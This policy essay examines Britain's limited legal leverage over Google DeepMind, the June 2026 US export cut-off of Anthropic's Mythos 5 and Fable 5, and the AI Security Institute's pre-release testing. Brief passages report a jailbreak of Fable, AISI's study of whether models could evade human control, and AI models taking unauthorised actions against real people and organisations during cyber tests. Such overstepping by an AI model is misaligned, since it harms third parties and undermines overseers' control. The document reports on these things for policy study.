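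### How many of the staff are in London

Alphabet publishes no headcount for Google DeepMind in London, and the British company's accounts do not show one because other companies employ the staff. The best current figure comes from a union campaign. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a forthcoming vote would give a union the right to negotiate for 1,200 DeepMind employees in London. Bargaining groups often leave out senior managers, so the full number may be somewhat higher. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the British total at 1,000 to 2,000.

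A company profile by Analytics Insight puts Google DeepMind's total staff at about 6,400 in 2025. It cites no source, though the figure is close to the 6,000 usually quoted. On these numbers, London has about a fifth of the staff, though the share could be anywhere from a sixth to a third. The wage bill is slight evidence for the upper part of that range. The London company's staff costs of £1,012 million in 2024 would average about £840,000 per person for 1,200 people, or about £500,000 for 2,000. Either average is conceivable for AI researchers whose pay includes Alphabet shares.

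It is harder to argue now than it was a few years ago that this fifth of the staff matters most. Bloomberg reported that many of the leaders driving Gemini are in Mountain View. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important project on AI for coding, moved there from Britain. Simon Bouton, who oversaw operational staff in London, was planning to leave for CuspAI, a London start-up. Kavukcuoglu is the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at Google.

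However, Google is keeping its London operation. *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026) announced in November that Google planned to buy 6 Pancras Square, and Hassabis is staying in the city. FutureSearch's central forecast is that DeepMind's British headcount will be 9 per cent higher in 2027 than in 2025, with a 25 to 30 per cent chance that it will be lower. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because FutureSearch attributes most of its uncertainty to the lack of a published headcount.

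### The memorandum of December 2025

The government's main attempt to get definite commitments from the laboratory is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published on 11 December 2025. The memorandum uses "Google DeepMind" as its name for the other party, Google LLC of Mountain View. No British company signed it.

Google's firmest commitments are about access. British scientists get priority access to AlphaGenome and also to the algorithm-designing system AlphaEvolve, the weather model WeatherNext and an "AI co-scientist" that acts as a virtual collaborator. AISI gets priority technical access to frontier models and a fuller exchange of technical information, including about signs that AI progress is speeding up. Google is less definite about the rest, saying it "may offer" engineers to government departments, will "explore" a version of Gemini for government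 and will "seek to develop" another based on England's national curriculum.

The memorandum commits the two sides only to working together to support the launch of automated materials laboratories. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) promises such a laboratory on the company's behalf and describes robots making and examining hundreds of materials a day.

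The memorandum is voluntary, so none of this binds Google, and ministers could not sue if it stopped co-operating. The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about December 2028. It does not define "priority", set a notice period for withdrawing access, or commit Google to keeping any job, research team or copy of a model in Britain. Both signatories have since left the posts they held when they signed, and Kendall's department no longer exists.

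Google has reasons to keep its word anyway, because it gains a large potential customer and the help of skilled government researchers. William Isaac, a director of responsibility at DeepMind, told Kahn that both sides would contribute people and resources to the research with AISI (*Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, 2025). But those reasons hold only while co-operation suits Google, and a government worried about a crisis needs to know what it could compel Google to do.

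### What British law could secure

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block, unwind or attach conditions to deals that threaten national security. It doesn't cover Google's purchase of DeepMind, because it applies only to deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, and Google bought the company almost seven years earlier. Ministers could use the Act if Alphabet sold the London company, because buyers of certain AI businesses must get approval first.

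The Act also covers transfers of assets such as software, algorithms and trade secrets. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. In principle they could also stop DeepMind's London company transferring its research to California. But that company does contract research for the rest of Alphabet, and in such arrangements the customer usually owns the results from the start. The company's only intangible asset is £1.2 million of goodwill. If Google LLC already owns the research, ministers have no transfer to block. A researcher moving to California does not count as an asset transfer either.

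Export controls could cover some of what the 2021 Act misses. British exporters need a licence to send listed goods, software and technology abroad, including electronically. Ministers added quantum computers and some semiconductor technology to the list in April 2024, but not the weights of general-purpose models. They could add weights without a new act of Parliament. Exporting any copy held in a British data centre would then require a licence, as would sharing London staff's research with California if ministers drafted the rule widely. The requirement would not bring back copies already abroad. If applied strictly, it would cut the London team out of Gemini, which would harm London permanently but Google only for a time.

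The Competition and Markets Authority can force an American company to undo a purchase, as it did when it ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to sell the image library Giphy. Meta completed the sale in 2023. But the authority normally has only four months from a deal's completion, or from when the deal becomes public, to open a full merger investigation. It also has newer powers over the largest digital companies, and in October 2025 it brought Google's search business under them, leaving out the Gemini assistant for now. These powers allow it to require Google to treat customers, publishers and competitors fairly, but not to halt a training run because a model seems dangerous.

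Parliament could pass a law requiring a licence for frontier research in Britain, for the sale of frontier models to British customers, or for both. A research licence would affect only people and machines in the country, while a sales licence would apply wherever Google kept the weights. The force of a sales licence would depend on how much Google wants British customers and whether ministers would be willing to cut off British hospitals and businesses from Gemini.

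Apple's dispute with the Home Office suggests what might happen if Britain gave Google an order it opposed. In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted customer data. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead of complying. The American government also objected, and that August its director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times later reported a narrower order covering only British users. Google could likewise withhold a model from Britain, and an American order to Google might contradict the British one.

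The remaining option is to take the company over. Ordinary compulsory purchase powers cover land, such as an office building in King's Cross, but taking a company requires an act of Parliament. Parliament can act quickly. In April 2025 it sat on a Saturday and, within the day, gave ministers power to direct British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, which had a Chinese owner. Scunthorpe's blast furnaces are fixed in place, whereas almost all the assets of DeepMind's London company are debts owed to it. At the end of 2024 it had assets of £687 million, of which other Alphabet companies owed £459 million and the tax authorities £212 million, so the state would mostly be buying claims on Alphabet and on itself. It would get no chips and, as far as the accounts show, no model. It would get the researchers only if the act also covered the Alphabet companies that employ them, and they would still be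 free to resign.

### Influence over people who live in Britain

All of these powers work better for stopping things in London than for obtaining anything from California. But Britain has influence, because Hassabis, who still advises on Gemini and on Alphabet's AGI strategy, lives under British law, as do more than a thousand of his colleagues. The government cannot seize a model, but it can question the people who build it, protect those who speak out and make some of them personally responsible for what they do.

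Information is the most realistic thing for Britain to demand. Parliament could require senior staff in Britain to report dangerous capabilities or serious security failures to AISI, with personal penalties for concealing them. Senior managers at banks already have personal duties of this kind. The duty would cover what people in London know, wherever the model weights are stored. Google could respond by telling its London researchers less about a model, but they could then contribute little to its development.

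Employment law offers another way to influence DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. British law overrides such clauses when a worker makes a protected disclosure of wrongdoing, and Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend them. The union's supporters want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on automated killing and surveillance. DeepMind's management replies that it would have to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday. British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, but Parliament could widen the list.

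Liguori thinks the staff have considerable leverage because models need constant work and the companies "cannot afford strikes". The Pentagon agreement is a reason for caution, since resignations did not stop it. A walkout in London would also leave perhaps four-fifths of the laboratory at work. Nor could the government rely on the staff's leverage, because researchers who would strike over a weapons contract might not strike because a minister wanted a release delayed.

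Britain's leverage over Google DeepMind depends on how easily Alphabet could move the work abroad. A sudden move would be expensive. Many researchers would refuse to go or would need American visas, and Alphabet would lose trained staff to its main competitors, since Anthropic is taking London offices for 800 people and OpenAI is expanding there too. That gives ministers some room to impose modest duties, such as reporting, without driving the laboratory away.

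Google can move control of Gemini from London to Mountain View gradually, which is much cheaper than moving it all at once, and it has already begun. It can hire the next team leader in Mountain View and offer promotions to Londoners willing to relocate. The King's Cross office would stay large and busy, but its staff would have less and less say over Gemini. British law does not require Google to tell ministers about these changes.

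## What the American cut-off of June 2026 showed about British access

British ministers have few ways to direct the work on Gemini. The American government has stronger powers over frontier developers, and in June 2026 it used them to bar foreigners from two of the world's most capable models. The Commerce Department imposed the ban in a letter to Anthropic, which owned the models, and could have sent the same letter to Google.

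### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against hacking. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Another company told the administration it had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

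The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, 10:21 p.m. in London, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which rival models would do without a jailbreak.

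The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work. Few can have relied heavily on Fable, which had been on sale for three days. But a technology executive interviewed for SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* said that some customers had set their software to use Anthropic's newest model automatically, so their automated tasks stopped.

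Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, but a bank in London could not. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

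### The legal instrument

Exporters usually check published rules to see whether they need a licence. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product, even if it would not otherwise need one. News Times (2026) quotes the letter as covering the supply of the models to "any destination worldwide" or any "foreign person", "until further notice".

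The letter applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under it, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a British colleague in the same office has exported it to Britain. The colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country the technology is exported to, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review explains.

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used that regulation to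 restrict sales to all foreigners, including Britons.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department itself advised that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no source code or technology. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. Legion, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so customers regained access through negotiation rather than the courts.

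The Commerce Department can cut off a model quickly because it can act alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments do review applications for export licences, so a foreign user who wants the model back under licence may have to wait for them as well as Commerce.

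### What London asked for and what it was told

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to press accounts. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (republished by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

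These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the government reportedly denied having asked for an exemption. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June only that Britain was "in touch with the US Government", and declined to discuss American export decisions. Britain received no exemption, whether or not London formally requested one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials in Washington had indicated they would rather lift the restriction for everyone than for particular allies. They lifted it for everyone on 30 June.

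Starmer and other leaders met Trump that week at the G7 summit in Évian, where several AI company heads, including Hassabis, joined a session. European leaders had hoped to raise the order there, but it was not discussed, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

British ministers responded by calling for more AI capability at home. Narayan, then the junior AI minister, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain". He argued that national defence now depended on AI capability, because armed forces use the best models in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. In industry, a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK responded by announcing plans for a British model.

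AISI had tested both models before their release, but there is no public confirmation that it kept access to them after 12 June, and the government refuses to give a running commentary on which models it tests. Lutnick's letter made no exception for friendly governments, and Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those the restrictions affected. AISI had also evaluated an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April. Anthropic had given that version to about 200 organisations, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of them could still use it. AISI most likely lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and perhaps kept the preview.

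In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though it gave comparable American bodies access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. There was no known order from Washington, and the company has given no public reason. The Cabinet Office told ITPro, for its article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI still worked with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A single omission does not establish a policy, but it shows that Britain can lose early access without any action by the Commerce Department.

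### Washington's first look at new models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed officials to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. A classified threshold determines which models the framework covers, so foreign governments cannot tell in advance whether it will cover a given model.

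The order expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a regime without an existing or new statute to support it. Export controls gave the administration another way to apply pressure. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

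OpenAI followed it within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic, announcing on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. ITPro reported that Anthropic offered Washington expanded early access to its models to help end the June controls. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

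Britain could fall up to a month behind under this arrangement even if no one cuts off its access. If a new model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, American agencies and their chosen partners can start repairing their systems while British hospitals and banks wait. AISI may see the model during that month, but only if the developer gives it access and Washington does not object. Google's memorandum with Britain does not specify whether AISI's "priority" access would come before or after the Americans' access.

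### The same letter addressed to Google

Suppose Lutnick sent Google a letter like the one he sent Anthropic, but naming the current Gemini models. Google probably does most of Gemini's training in the United States, so the models would count as American technology. American export rules would also apply to any copy of the weights in a British data centre.

Google's customers would probably be affected in much the same way as Anthropic's were. Google usually knows roughly where its users are but not their citizenship, so the quickest way to comply would be to withdraw the models everywhere. The disruption would be wider, because Google builds Gemini into its search engine and office software.

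For Google's own researchers, the effect would depend on citizenship, residence and the work they do:

| Person and activity | Would Google need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A British customer in Leeds asks Gemini a question | Yes, on the department's view | Lutnick's letter treated remote use as an export, which lawyers dispute |
| A British researcher in King's Cross works with the weights | Yes | A foreign person abroad would receive the technology |
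| An American researcher in King's Cross does the same | Probably | The technology would still go to a foreign destination |
| A British researcher in California on a work visa does the same | Yes | It would be a deemed export to Britain |
| A British researcher in California with permanent residency does the same | No | The rules do not treat American permanent residents as foreign |
| A researcher in London sends a new training method to California | No | The letter would restrict what Google sends out, not what it receives |

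The legal case for locking out researchers is stronger than the case for cutting off customers. A customer never receives the weights, but a researcher who adjusts them or traces a fault through them handles the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether access to Fable counts as an export, but excludes Anthropic employees who use the weights directly from that argument. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems, whether they work in the United States or abroad. A court might therefore restore British customers' access to Gemini but leave DeepMind's London researchers locked out.

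On Monday, a British researcher in King's Cross would be unable to experiment on the named models, inspect their weights or, in the department's view, even prompt them. The same would apply to Hassabis, a British citizen who advises on Gemini from London. Both could continue to work with AlphaGenome or any other system the letter did not name.

It is less clear whether they could help to train the next Gemini. Lutnick's letter named particular models, so a similar letter might not cover an unreleased successor, though the department could name the successor in another letter. But developers use their current model to write code, produce training data and grade experiments for the next, so a London team without it would be at a disadvantage from the start.

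Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. Google would have a strong reason to seek an exemption just as fast. About a fifth of its DeepMind staff work in London, and the letter would also affect its offices in Paris, Zurich and Toronto and foreign researchers in California who lack permanent residency. An exemption limited to employees of Google LLC might still leave out the London staff, who work for various Alphabet companies.

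Only Google could apply for the licences. The British government could lobby, as it reportedly did in June, or retaliate. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid businesses in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that harm British interests. Ministers could give such an order to Alphabet's British companies, but an administrator in California, not those companies, would close the Londoners' accounts.

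Washington has less reason to send Google such a letter than it had with Anthropic. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic because the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, whereas Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its technology. Stopping work on Gemini would also give China an advantage. But OpenAI was not in a public fight with the administration either, and it still had to restrict the release of GPT-5.6.

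The threat of sudden limits on foreign staff could hurt London even if no letter ever came. An American company that expects such limits has a reason to give its most sensitive work to American citizens and permanent residents, preferably in the United States. Google is already moving the leadership of Gemini to California for its own reasons, and the June order gives it another.

### How much dependence the episode proves

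Americans lost Fable too, which suggests that Washington was not trying to punish or exclude Britain. City AM reports that officials mainly wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models while they assessed the risk. If so, the order was more like a product recall than an embargo, although Americans still regained access first.

Americans also had more ways to challenge the cut-off. Legion went to a federal court. Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department within a week (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) and questioned Kessler in person a month later. The British government could only appeal to the administration. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that a purely American dispute is enough to create a problem for Britain, even if the United States is not hostile to it.

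The damage was small because the cut-off was short and Britain kept access to nearly everything else. Opus 4.8 still worked, as did OpenAI's and Google's public models. Most British users had to use the second-best tool for 19 days. A longer order covering all three leading American developers would be much worse, but nobody has yet tried one, and it would also do far more harm to the United States.

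American companies need foreign customers. DW put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $47 billion a year as the company prepared to go public. The administration also wants the world to adopt American AI. Cameron Kerry, acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, thinks the order undermined that aim. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls that the leaks led foreign governments to look for alternatives to American technology, and says the distrust lasted even after the Obama administration changed its policies.

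This is a good reason to expect that Britain will usually be able to buy models like Fable, which Anthropic said it had supplied to hundreds of millions of people. It is less reassuring about Mythos. Anthropic supplies that model only to selected organisations, so foreign sales matter much less, and Washington worries about its skill at hacking. Commercial pressure is weakest for the models a government would most want in a cyber attack. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out.

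Open-weight models are a more dependable safeguard, because nobody can switch off a copy Britain already holds. By 3 December the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap is wider in cyber security. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), close to the five to seven months an AISI official estimated in a June interview (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 2026).

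A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, in which an attacker runs code of its choice, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. It was already a capable hacking tool, but a defender relying on it would have missed many flaws that an attacker with a better model could use.

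Britain could afford to run such a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. One working copy would therefore need about 30 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, and a national service would need many copies.

The harder problem is political, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that Britain should not rely on them. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, Britain could replace its fallback model every few months and stay about the same distance from the frontier. If they stopped, it would have only the last version it had downloaded, or weaker models from elsewhere.

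For much everyday work, a model three months old is good enough. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told its parliament after the cut-off that frontier models were useful for "specific use cases", such as advanced research. Similarly, Britain could run most public services on open-weight models through a long American cut-off, with some inconvenience, but it has no equivalent to the best American models for cyber defence.

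### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models at each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not name the algorithms or describe the methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

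Britain learned more about the discovery than the public did because the United States briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), but it saw no immediate danger. British officials could therefore begin to judge which systems to protect, even though they do not control the models that found the weaknesses.

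The briefing is good evidence that Britain's intelligence ties are useful. Those ties did not get Britain an exemption for two commercial products in June, but in December they brought it a warning about one of the most sensitive discoveries an AI model has made. The American government may be more willing to share a model's findings than the model itself. A warning is enough for a country that needs to replace its encryption, but a country that wants to search its own systems for other weaknesses needs the model.

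The companies went to Washington first because they are American and the discovery affected American security. Google would probably do the same if Gemini made such a discovery, even if researchers in King's Cross noticed it first. Google's voluntary memorandum with Britain does not require it to tell London at the same time as Washington.

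## What the AI Security Institute can see and what it can decide

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models itself, often before their public release, so British officials do not always have to wait for Washington to tell them what a new model can do. AISI is the best example of how Britain might influence frontier AI without owning a developer. But developers choose whether to give it access, and Parliament has given it no power to delay or block a model's release.

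### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, with initial funding of £100 million. A month later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, the investor who had asked in 2018 whether the government should have stopped Google buying DeepMind. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit.

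Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025) added that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or deciding what counts as bias, and that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Three days before the renaming, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The institute needs American companies' co-operation, which gave it good reason to prefer the word "security".

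AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Its director is Henry de Zoete. In 2025 it advertised funding of about £66 million a year. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not give AISI's share. The Cabinet Office calls AISI the best-funded body of its kind in the world (quoted in AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

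These sums are small for this industry. The whole £500 million is little more than Google's planned capital spending for an average day in 2026. Britain can be among the best in the world at testing frontier models partly because testing costs much less than training.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July gave it more direct access to the prime minister. Lord Vallance chairs Burnham's AI Taskforce, and on 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself.

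### How a test before release works

A test begins when a developer agrees to it. AISI and the developer negotiate what the testers may use, how long they may use it, and what they may publish. The testers normally access a nearly finished model remotely, as a customer would, while the developer keeps the weights.

To test a model properly, testers need more access than a customer gets. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that the developers provided deep access to their systems. OpenAI supplied versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, along with internal information about its safeguards.

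With this access, AISI can measure what a model can do without safeguards. It gives the model questions and practical problems in biology and chemistry, and has it try to break into simulated computer networks. It usually runs each test several times because results vary. Separately, its staff try to get past the safeguards that ordinary users will face. A model might be very dangerous without safeguards but hard to misuse with them, or the reverse. According to Hansard, AISI also studies whether models could evade human control and how inclined they are to act against their instructions.

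The company learns the findings first so that it can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. AISI also briefs ministers and security officials. The public sees much less, because AISI publishes only some results, often after the model's release, and developers summarise others in the documents accompanying their models. After Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, but Hansard records that the minister would not say.

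Developers also have some say over what outside testers publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of one evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

If the results are bad, the company decides what to do. It can strengthen the safeguards, limit the model to selected customers, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. AISI can argue with the company and warn ministers, and ministers can call the chief executive.

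According to RUSI, developers concede that many evaluations use harmless substitutes for the real danger, and that scores depend on chance and on the tools testers connect to the model. Users will keep inventing better tools for months after AISI finishes testing.

Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. AISI changed its procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). If a government wants access to unreleased models with their safeguards off, it has to be able to contain them.

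### Two evaluations from 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July.

ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws they used, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and gives partial credit for progress towards a break-in. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski, who summarise the assessment, add that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

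They also caution that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to find their maximum ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Kimi K3's overall score also came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which leaves a wide margin of error. But the result fits with the AI Security Institute's other work, in which two other recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

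AISI tested Kimi K3 without needing an American developer's permission. The assessment gave British organisations a few days' warning of what attackers would soon be able to use, but Britain could not use it to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

On 1 December, AISI reported a more striking result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. No model had beaten AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview did.

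The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no defenders fought back, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. How much the mistake helped is unclear, and a company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But both models did original security research during the test, and the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to explain by luck.

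AISI concluded that its results supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had already given both models for cyber risk. Both models had been released by the time AISI published. The Cabinet Office has confirmed that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but has not confirmed what AISI told OpenAI then or whether OpenAI changed anything.

### A tester without legal powers

AISI is a team of civil servants with no statutory basis. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, says that AISI is not a regulator. It also says that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will tell it about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee's list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of any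 power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Another of those gaps is the use of models inside laboratories before release. A developer may use its strongest model for research for months before offering it to customers. A test timed to the release date would come too late to prevent any harm the model does before then, and it would miss a model the company never released.

Voluntary access had problems from the start. In 2024 MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite agreeing to at Bletchley, and asked the next government to name them (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access then improved. In October 2025 Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested more than 30 models, working with developers before and after release (Hansard). In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that it was one of the few laboratories to have engaged with every frontier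 company before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the European market. But RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI's lack of power has probably helped it, because a company can show AISI an embarrassing result without giving evidence to a body that might fine it. Giving AISI the right to stop releases could make developers less open, which is a reason to give any such power to a separate regulator.

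### The dispute over access in September 2026

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI had at first looked like the company's own choice.

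An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that Washington came first "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and said it was working with the government to include foreign partners as soon as it could. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

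The White House only had to make a request, without issuing an order or using the Commerce Department's export powers. British ministers had no right of access to enforce in response.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan told Parliament the next day that the government had worked with the laboratories and Washington to keep AISI's early access. The talks had taken place at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan added that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

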